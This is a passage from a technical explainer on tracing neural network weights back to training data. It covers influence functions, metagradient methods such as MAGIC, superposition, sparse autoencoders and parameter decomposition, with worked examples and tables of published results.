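−(1/n) × (S⁻¹s)ᵢ × (X⁻¹x)ⱼ

This has the same form as the recorded contribution, an error at output i times an activation at input j. The two inverse matrices correct for the rest of the data. For instance, if input j is often strongly active, one example has a smaller effect, because many other examples would adjust the same weight if it were left out.

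EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, drops part of the independence assumption. It uses S and X only to find directions in which the slopes and the inputs are uncorrelated. In another pass through the training data, it measures the average squared gradient for each pair of an output direction and an input direction. To correct an example's gradient, it rewrites the gradient in these directions, divides each entry by the corresponding measured value plus λ, and converts the result back. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from EK-FAC and used K-FAC in their main experiments.

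Cheaper methods simplify further:

- Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares an example's gradient with the gradient of the measured quantity, so for a single weight it gives just the example's gradient for that weight.
- TRAK compresses gradients at random, treats the network as linear in its weights and can average over several trained models.
- TrackStar also compresses gradients, and corrects them with a matrix of their own average products.

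Because compression blends the weights together, TRAK and TrackStar are suited to questions about a model's behaviour and not to questions about one weight.

### Differentiating through the run

MAGIC computes the slopes exactly by differentiating back through every training step with a routine called REPLAY. The result, a metagradient, gives the slope of one measured quantity with respect to each training example. MAGIC doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

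REPLAY keeps a list Δ with one number for each weight, which gives the effect that a small change to that weight at that moment would have on the final measurement. At the end of the run, Δ is the gradient of the measurement itself. If the measurement is the first weight of a two-weight network, Δ starts as (1, 0). The routine then goes back through the run one step at a time. At each step it multiplies what the example added to the weights by Δ, which gives that step's share of the slope, and then works out Δ for one step earlier. For the run A, B, A it gives:

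| Step, last first | Added to the weights | Δ after the step | Share of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.375, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.375 |
| B | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.5, 0) | −0.125 |
| A | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.125 |

B's slope is −0.125 and A's is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, as in the Jacobian above. Under plain gradient descent, the metagradient is the list of recorded contributions, each scaled by how much of it remains after later training. For Adam, the routine also carries derivatives for the optimizer's running averages, so it includes an example's effect on the size of later steps.

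The backward pass needs the weights as they were at every step. Saving them all would take too much space, so REPLAY keeps a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them. For a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T training steps and storage for about log T saved states. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image network, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

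The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change to a multiplier changes the slopes only a little. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Developers can look for a smoother variant of the recipe. They can also train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis there, but then they cannot trace the data from those first steps.

### Agreement with retraining

The standard test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and record the change in some quantity. They compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The quantity could be the value of a single weight, but MAGIC's published scores use the loss on test examples.

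Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data. On ResNet-9, an image network trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. The comparison puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because researchers usually use such methods to predict the average over many retrained models, not one particular model's behaviour.

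MAGIC's scores can fall as more data is removed, because a slope describes only small changes. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.91 for a ResNet-9 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. When they fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on short stories, the score stayed above 0.99 in both cases. That fine-tuning took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, which probably kept the effects of the data nearly linear.

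*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines where such predictions go wrong. It studies a faster relative of MAGIC that follows each example's effect through the training run but approximates the curvature at each step. The original method assumes plain gradient descent, so the researchers derived a version for AdamW. To obtain the true effects, they removed an example from a single training step and repeated the rest of the run. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and true effects for models trained with AdamW.

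| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped everywhere, but the learning rate mattered about as much. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues then broke down the remaining error. Nearly all of it came from estimating the change to the weights, and very little from converting that change into a change in loss. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. For examples seen in the last few steps, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect. They measured the error over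 all the weights together, so they do not show how it is spread among individual weights.

They also derived a formula that estimates this error for each example without retraining. On two small image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. A person tracing a weight could use the formula to discard the least reliable entries.

### The cost of covering every weight

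Each replay gives one row, which covers a single weight. The backward pass starts with a 1 for that weight and 0 for all the others, and the replay takes as much compute as three to five training runs. Tracing every weight in the largest SwaFlow model would take 3.7 billion replays, or the compute of more than 11 billion training runs. Influence functions with K-FAC need far less compute here because the same two inverted matrices serve all the weights in a layer, but they again rely on the doubtful assumptions about the minimum and the curvature.

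Forward-mode differentiation can also build the Jacobian by columns. Each pass starts with a change to one example's multiplier and follows its effect through the run from beginning to end, which gives the slopes for all the weights at once. The full Jacobian therefore takes one pass per example, however many weights there are. The story model above had 92 million weights but only 2,048 fine-tuning examples, so it would need 2,048 passes. Retraining without each example in turn would take a similar amount of computation and give the true effects instead of slopes. Neither method is practical for pretraining, which can involve billions of examples.

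Gunn's method uses forward passes more efficiently. Each pass changes all the multipliers at once in a random direction and stores how the final weights respond, including higher derivatives, which describe how the response curves. Researchers can later combine the stored results to predict what any measurement would be if a small set of examples had been left out. They don't have to choose the measurement before training, so in principle one set of passes covers every weight.

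Gunn tested this on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names. With 500 passes, Gunn predicted what the loss on "max" would be if all 18 names containing an "x" were removed. Predictions using higher derivatives were more accurate than those using slopes alone. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the measurement responds stably to changes in the data. Gunn did not test the method on single weights.

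Random noise would also limit a trace made this way. By Gunn's bound, the noise in an estimated slope depends on the combined size of all the slopes in the row, and it falls only with the square root of the number of passes. An example with an unusually large effect on a weight would stand out, but recovering typical effects would take about as many passes as there are examples, so the method would no longer save computation.

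### Combining related questions

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the number of replays when someone has many questions about the same model. If V is a table with the gradient of each measured quantity, or query, in its columns, the effects of all the training examples on all the queries are

Y = VᵀJ

Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from any weighted mixture of the query gradients returns the same mixture of the rows of Y. If 500 queries depend on the training data in similar ways, 50 well-chosen mixtures might contain most of the information in the 500 rows. After each replay, a forward pass computes how much every row overlaps with the mixture just measured. Each row's estimate is the part of it that the measured mixtures can reproduce.

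Their two methods differ in how they choose the mixtures. MAGE aims for the smallest total error in Y. It takes the mixtures along which the query gradients are largest, so queries with large effects count most. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, which suits the LDS. For 500 queries and a random 1% of the data removed, the scores were:

| Replays | Method | ResNet-9 | Story model |
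|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Exact rows for 50 of the queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC, exact rows for all queries | 0.91 | 0.995 |

In the first row of the table, the method measured 50 queries exactly and estimated the other 450 from their overlap with the measured ones. With a fifth of the replays, SPELL reached about half of the exact score. MAGE scored lower, but it recovered Y well as a whole. With 100 replays on the ResNet-9, its overall relative error was 0.16. In that network, the size of the data's effect varied by more than eight orders of magnitude between queries, and in a set of 1,000 queries the top quarter accounted for 99% of the total. MAGE recovered the rows for those top queries almost exactly but gave little information about the small ones.

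These savings would probably be smaller for single weights. MAGE chooses its mixtures based on which query gradients are large and point in similar directions. When each query is a single weight, its gradient has a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The gradients are all the same size and don't overlap, so MAGE has no basis for choosing one mixture over another. Rows for related weights, such as those feeding one node, may still be similar, but someone would have to measure them to find out. Sketching is better suited to answering a few hundred related questions about a model's behaviour than to accounting for all of its weights.

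### Full runs and short windows

Most of the high scores for MAGIC come from image networks and short fine-tuning runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters. The training data mixed web text with four families of synthetic arithmetic:

- worked examples, which show each step of a calculation in the format of the test;
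- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words;
- code traces, which write them as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Lee and colleagues kept 200 add-then-multiply problems for testing, and the 152M model learned to solve all of them. MAGIC estimated how removing each 512-token block of training text would change the loss on these test problems.

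The calculation broke down over the full training run of the 86M model, which took 30,518 steps. The running derivative Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backwards. At that rate it doubles about every 155 steps and, after roughly 20,000 steps, exceeds the largest number the common 32-bit format can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of Δ during the backward pass, which did not change the model. Every block now had a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. Each figure is based on only 12 retrained models, and neither differs significantly from chance. Stronger damping in the optimizer did not solve the problem, because the models then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

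Here Δ grows, whereas in the three-step run it shrank from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Under plain gradient descent, each step multiplies a small change by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature in the direction of the change. Upward curvature makes the change shrink, as long as the steps are small, and downward curvature makes it grow. If a small change keeps doubling over thousands of steps, removing one block can lead to a substantially different network. The slope at the start is then a poor guide to the outcome, even if it is calculated exactly. Tracing a single weight would probably have the same problem, because its backward pass goes through the same steps.

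Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152M model from four saved checkpoints for 100 steps each, on blocks it had not been trained on, and traced only those steps. They checked each 100-step run by retraining 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over eight test problems |
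|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The method thus worked before, during and after the model learned the skill, though less well when correct answers first appeared. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the steps, scored only 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of 152M models.

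Windows cannot be much longer than this. For the 86M model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Larger batches gave a higher LDS but also came with fewer steps, so the experiment does not separate the effects of batch size and step count. The main run of the 152M model had 91,553 steps, so a 100-step window covers about a thousandth of it. A trace through such a window explains how a weight changed from its value at the start of the window, but not how it reached that value.

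Even in windows where the predictions were accurate, the ranking of individual blocks did not carry over from one run to another. Lee and colleagues repeated a window on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between the runs' scores were between −0.01 and 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A list of the documents that most affected a weight is therefore likely to hold only for the training run it came from.

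Patterns by family did carry over. When the 152M model began to solve test problems, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the full data. Web text's share of each group was less than a fifth of its share of the full data. Similar patterns appeared in other runs and at both model sizes. Blocks from the two arithmetic families had strong helpful and harmful effects, which largely cancelled in the average.

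Lee and colleagues measured each family's overall effect by removing the whole family and training for eight passes over the remaining data, starting from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of blocks at random.

| Removed | Test problems solved, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 of 200 |
| Worked examples | 0 of 200 |
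| Primitive facts | 126 of 200 |
| Code traces | 139 of 200 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 of 200 |

The order of the four families matches their share of the most helpful blocks in the 100-step window. Part of the worked examples' effect comes from their format, which the test also uses. Primitive facts came second on both measures, even though they neither use that format nor chain operations together.

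## Choosing a unit larger than a single weight

Every method so far tries to explain a weight's value, but that value is partly arbitrary. Suppose node A in the spam filter has weights of 0.8 on "free" and −0.5 on "invoice", and a weight of 1 to the output. For an e-mail with "free" twice and "invoice" once, A's activation is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so A adds 1.1 to the score. Multiplying both incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the activation to 16 − 5 = 11, but A still adds 11 × 0.1 = 1.1. The original and rescaled filters give the same score for every e-mail because A is a ReLU node (rectified linear unit), which passes on positive sums unchanged.

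Training changes the weight on "free" by different amounts in the two filters. For a spam e-mail that contains "free" once, both filters give a score of 0.8 if B is inactive. The gradient for this weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so it is −0.2 in the original filter and −0.02 in the rescaled one. With a learning rate of 0.5, the e-mail adds 0.1 to the original weight of 0.8 and 0.01 to the rescaled weight of 8. The larger weight gets the smaller recorded contribution, although both weights have the same effect on the score.

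Rescaling also creates some of the flat directions that cause problems for the influence function. If a ReLU node's incoming weights grow by 1% and its outgoing weights shrink to match, the loss stays the same. Every working ReLU node therefore adds at least one direction without curvature, where the influence estimate depends on the damping.

Many language models use activation functions smoother than ReLU, so their MLP nodes cannot be rescaled exactly without changing the output. But their attention heads can be changed in more ways that leave the output the same. A head reads information into internal channels with one matrix and writes it out with another, and in between it only averages the channels over tokens. Suppose two channels hold p and q, and the head writes out ap + bq. If the channels held p + q and p − q instead, the head would produce the same output with output weights (a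 + b)/2 and (a − b)/2.

A weight's position is arbitrary too. If A and B swap all their weights, the filter's output doesn't change. The 8,192 nodes in one MLP layer of the largest SwaFlow model could be in any order, and the number of possible orders has more than 28,000 digits. The same job can end up in different places in runs with different starting values, so averaging the weight from input 5 to node 12 over several runs would mix unrelated numbers. Within one run, a weight still has a definite value and history, but they belong to one of many equivalent networks.

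### Several features in one weight

Superposition is a more serious problem because it combines several jobs in a single weight. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs but has to pass on three topics. Each topic has its own direction, a pair of values: (1, 0) for sport, (−0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (−0.6, −0.8) for law. To pass on a topic, the layer needs the outer product of that topic's direction with itself. The sum of these three products gives the layer's four weights.

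| Part | Input 1 to output 1 | Input 2 to output 1 | Input 1 to output 2 | Input 2 to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.36 | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.64 |
| Law | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Weight | 1.72 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |

Each topic has a later ReLU node that takes the dot product of the layer's outputs with that topic's direction. For a text about cooking, the layer's outputs are (−1.032, 1.024), and the cooking node's activation is 1.44. The dot products for the other two nodes are negative, so those nodes stay at zero. A text about sport or law also activates only its own topic's node. The layer can therefore distinguish three topics with two outputs, as long as the topics rarely occur together.

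No weight in this layer comes from one topic alone. The first weight is 1.72 because all three topics add to it, so tracing it would lead to texts on all three. Two other weights are zero because the contributions from cooking and law cancel out. Someone who ignored those weights would miss part of how the layer handles cooking and law.

### Networks with readable weights

Researchers have nevertheless read individual weights successfully. The car-detecting node in *Visualizing Weights* comes from InceptionV1, a network in which many nodes respond to one recognisable thing. The same article multiplies weights along paths that run through several layers. Such products avoid part of the rescaling problem. In the spam filter, the product of A's weight on "free" and its outgoing weight is 0.8 in both versions. One InceptionV1 node combines several detectors that distinguish black-and-white from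 colour. The multiplied weights showed that, together, these detectors respond to an absence of colour in the centre of the image patch.

Multiplying out the weights can also hide an effect. Some nodes detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on. One group of inputs responds to fine patterns on the left and another to fine patterns on the right, and each is inhibited by the opposite arrangement. The two groups cancel in the products, so fine patterns appear to have no effect on the node. The researchers also looked mostly at the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones mattered. They hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would be easier to read.

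Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later trained language models of this kind for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. In a record of the updates, each reset to zero would be a separate term that, like weight decay, belongs to no training example.

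Sparsity makes single weights more meaningful partly because it limits the number of equivalent versions of a network. Swapping or rescaling nodes leaves zero weights at zero, but replacing nodes p and q with p + q and p − q usually makes some zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 weights:

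1. In the first MLP layer, one node becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first node to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second node's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit, for closing nested lists, averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

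Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found that circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes that served several functions.

The quotation-mark circuit explains what weights do in one task, but they could do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on general text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to describe where those tokens occur. Then they restored the weight only where the program applied. For the description to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance,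 restoring the weight only where the program did not apply had to recover at most 25%, and the program had to apply to no more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
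| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them comes from sparsity. One weight in the code model mattered almost only for the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a node active on numbers had nine nonzero incoming weights, and different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

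Most of the descriptions were about one token or its neighbour. The programs could not express meanings such as "this passage refers to a person", so some weights that failed the test may still have a simple role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that their test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. For dense models, which include nearly all models in use, the reliable rate of around 1% is a strong reason to look for another unit.

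### Neurons, heads and features

The main candidates differ in how they relate to the network's own weights.

| Unit | What it is | Made of the network's weights? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A node with its incoming and outgoing weights | Yes | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | The matrices that decide where a head looks and what it copies | Yes | May have several jobs or share one job with other heads |
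| SAE feature | A direction in a layer's activations | No | Many features change when researchers repeat the search |
| Parameter component | One of several pieces that add up to the weights | Yes | Requires a costly search, so far only in small models |

Neurons and heads are convenient units because the architecture defines them, so two people studying the same model will mean the same thing by "head 3 in layer 5". Each unit also includes all the weights that rescaling changes together. Chen, Luo and Pan used the head as their unit when they linked induction heads to repetitive text. But superposition affects these units too. In the three-topic layer, the first output is positive for sport and negative for both cooking and law.

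A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the topic directions themselves. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient z is zero on most inputs. If the search worked perfectly on the three-topic layer, it would return the three topic directions, even though the layer has only two outputs.

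The results depend on the seed, which sets the SAE's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, varied more between seeds than an older type based on ReLU. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the complete list of features the model uses.

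The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. But groups of unstable features covered the same small set of dimensions in every run. Each SAE divided those dimensions differently, much as one attention head can hold p and q and another p + q and p − q.

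More data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK-type SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share at the same data sizes rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Even the smallest SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction is not evidence that someone else would find the same features.

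Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that there is one underlying set of features, and that larger SAEs find more of it, beginning with the most common. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, about 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These tests varied size and data rather than the seed, but the results fit the other findings if common features are stable and rare ones are not. A very large SAE, such as the one for Llama 3 8B, would then match poorly overall because many of its features would be rare.

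Maps of how features affect each other are even less stable. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one feature to zero and checked which features a TopK SAE selected at the next layer. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases, because many features lie just below the cutoff. A map made with one seed also lost much of its content when Li transferred it to another seed.

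Even a stable feature is a product of many weights in earlier layers, not a piece of the weights themselves, and the SAE doesn't identify which weights produce it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights themselves. It looks for the rows of the three-topic table when only the bottom line is known. The parts should meet four conditions:

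- they add up to the network's weights;
- the network needs only a few of them on any one input;
- removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged;
- each part is as simple as possible.

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), made every part as large as the whole network, so splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 670 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe two further problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Users had to choose in advance how many parts each input should need, and the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. APD also judged a part's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

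Their own method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is an outer product u ⊗ v. Multiplying it by an input gives u scaled by how strongly the input matches v. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires. For example, the three-topic layer has three natural parts in a 2-by-2 matrix.

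A small trained network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number m between its importance and 1:

W′ = Σ m (u ⊗ v), with g ≤ m ≤ 1

A necessary subcomponent keeps its full strength, while a removable one can be scaled to any level between zero and full strength. Training adjusts the subcomponents so that replacing W with W′ preserves the network's original output. A penalty on importance pushes as many values of g as possible towards zero. SPD recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including some on which APD had failed.

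The three-topic layer shows why it matters to test different combinations. For a text about cooking, the sport and law parts seem removable, because the law node stays at zero whether both are present (it receives −0.2) or both are gone (it receives −0.28). But removing only the law part gives the law node an input of 0.08, which makes it slightly active. Random values of m would reveal this error in only about 3% of tries, and with thousands of subcomponents, harmful combinations can be much rarer.

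*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD uses random values of m and also values found by an optimizer, which searches the allowed range for those that change the output most. The subcomponents have to keep the output close to the original even in these worst cases. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which encourages it to put unrelated computations in separate subcomponents. Whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, so the total always equals the original weights. VPD treats this matrix as removable on every input.

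Without the third condition, a decomposition could meet the other conditions by having a separate part for every training text, each of which gives the right output for that text. Only one part would be necessary at a time, but the collection would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Leaving some of the supposedly unnecessary parts switched on reveals the problem, because they change the output.

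### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They left out the matrices that convert between tokens and internal values and split the other 24 into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these had any noticeable importance after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them, or about 2%, at each token.

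The researchers measured how well the parts reproduced the model by comparing the model's average loss with its loss after removing subcomponents in several ways. For each loss, they also reported what share of the original model's training computation it had taken to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in use, without the leftover matrix | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
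| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sum of the parts is thus close to the original, but the few parts marked as important perform like a much less trained model. The results were even worse when a search picked harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities differ from the original ones, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the output no longer resembled the original model's. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well a good decomposition should withstand such searches.

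Transcoders are separate networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. With all four MLP layers replaced, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When both were trained for the same goal, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but it performed better in tests that differed from the training goal.

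VPD also did not split its parts more finely as its capacity increased. Across an eightfold range, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (by a stricter count than the one above), whereas the transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. This gives VPD an advantage for tracing, since the number of things to trace depends less on a setting the researcher chose.

Some functions were spread across several attention heads. In the second layer, one head attended most strongly to the previous token, but several others also attended to it. A single pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produced much of this behaviour in all of these heads, so taking one head as the unit would have captured only part of it.

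For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction and found 150. The two strongest paths through them were easy to follow:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess" and pass on a signal for female words. Attention in the last layer moves this signal to "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". Removing the last subcomponent in this path makes the model predict "his".
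- Subcomponents in the first and third MLP layers respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Six subcomponents from these paths were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else was off, but they are not the whole mechanism. When the optimizer chose which of the others to leave partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the full set of 150, the same test gave 0.443. The other subcomponents apparently hold back competing predictions. One of the six also responded to scientific text, so even these parts are not perfectly separate.

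The researchers then edited by hand a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its list u, which determines what it writes, with the direction for the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that they chose an easy case, in which a few subcomponents dealt almost only with emoticons.

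They name other limits. The model is small, and they studied only a few of its behaviours. Their maps show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular text, but not the full calculation that connects them. They have no general measure of how simple a part is. They tried grouping subcomponents that work together across layers, but did not tune the method carefully.

### From parts back to data

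VPD can show what a subcomponent of the weights does, but not which training data produced it. It runs text through the finished network and checks which subcomponents the output depends on, so it uses no record of training. The text that activates a subcomponent may differ from the text that shaped it. For example, a subcomponent that helps close angle brackets in web pages could have formed mainly through training on mathematical notation.

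The pieces could still make a record of the updates easier to read. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each gradient in terms of the subcomponents, to see which ones a training step strengthens or weakens. The overlap between one input's update, e ⊗ x, and a subcomponent u ⊗ v is

(e · u) × (x · v)

This is large if the input matches what the subcomponent reads and writing more of its output would reduce the error. Suppose that in the three-topic layer, each text's input is its topic's direction and its error signal is 0.1 times that direction.

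| Text | Added to the first weight | Overlap with the cooking part |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| Cooking | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| Law | 0.036 | 0.008 |

The cooking and law texts add the same amount to the first weight, so we can't tell them apart from its record, and the sport text adds more than either. The cooking text clearly has the largest overlap with the cooking part.

The parts overlap one another, so an update's overlap with each part is not an exact share of the update. VPD also defines its parts using the finished weights, so early in training the same directions may have had a different function or none. Decomposing several checkpoints would show when a part took its final form, but each checkpoint would need a new search.

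## Finding the training examples behind a head, neuron or feature

One way to start tracing a head, neuron or feature is to run many texts through the finished model and list the ones that activate it most. This takes little compute and needs no gradients, checkpoints or record of training. Geva and colleagues did this in 2021 for MLP nodes in a language model, using the model's own training texts, and found that the top texts for a node often shared a phrase or a topic.

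Such a list shows what the unit responds to now, even if it contains only training texts. Suppose the spam filter's weight from "free" to A is 0.8 after training. An e-mail with "free" five times gives A an activation of 4 and goes to the top of the list, although the e-mails that formed the weight contained the word only once. The ranking also doesn't take the error into account. A spam e-mail and an ordinary one that each contain "free" once activate A equally, but during training one raised the weight and the other lowered it.

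Activation is still a useful first filter. A text's gradient for a ReLU node's weights is zero unless the text activates the node, so a text that helped form the node must have activated it when the model trained on that text. By the end of training, though, different texts may activate the node.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The list can also mislead about what the unit responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the top sentences for neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by dataset. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

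Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Highest score in a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

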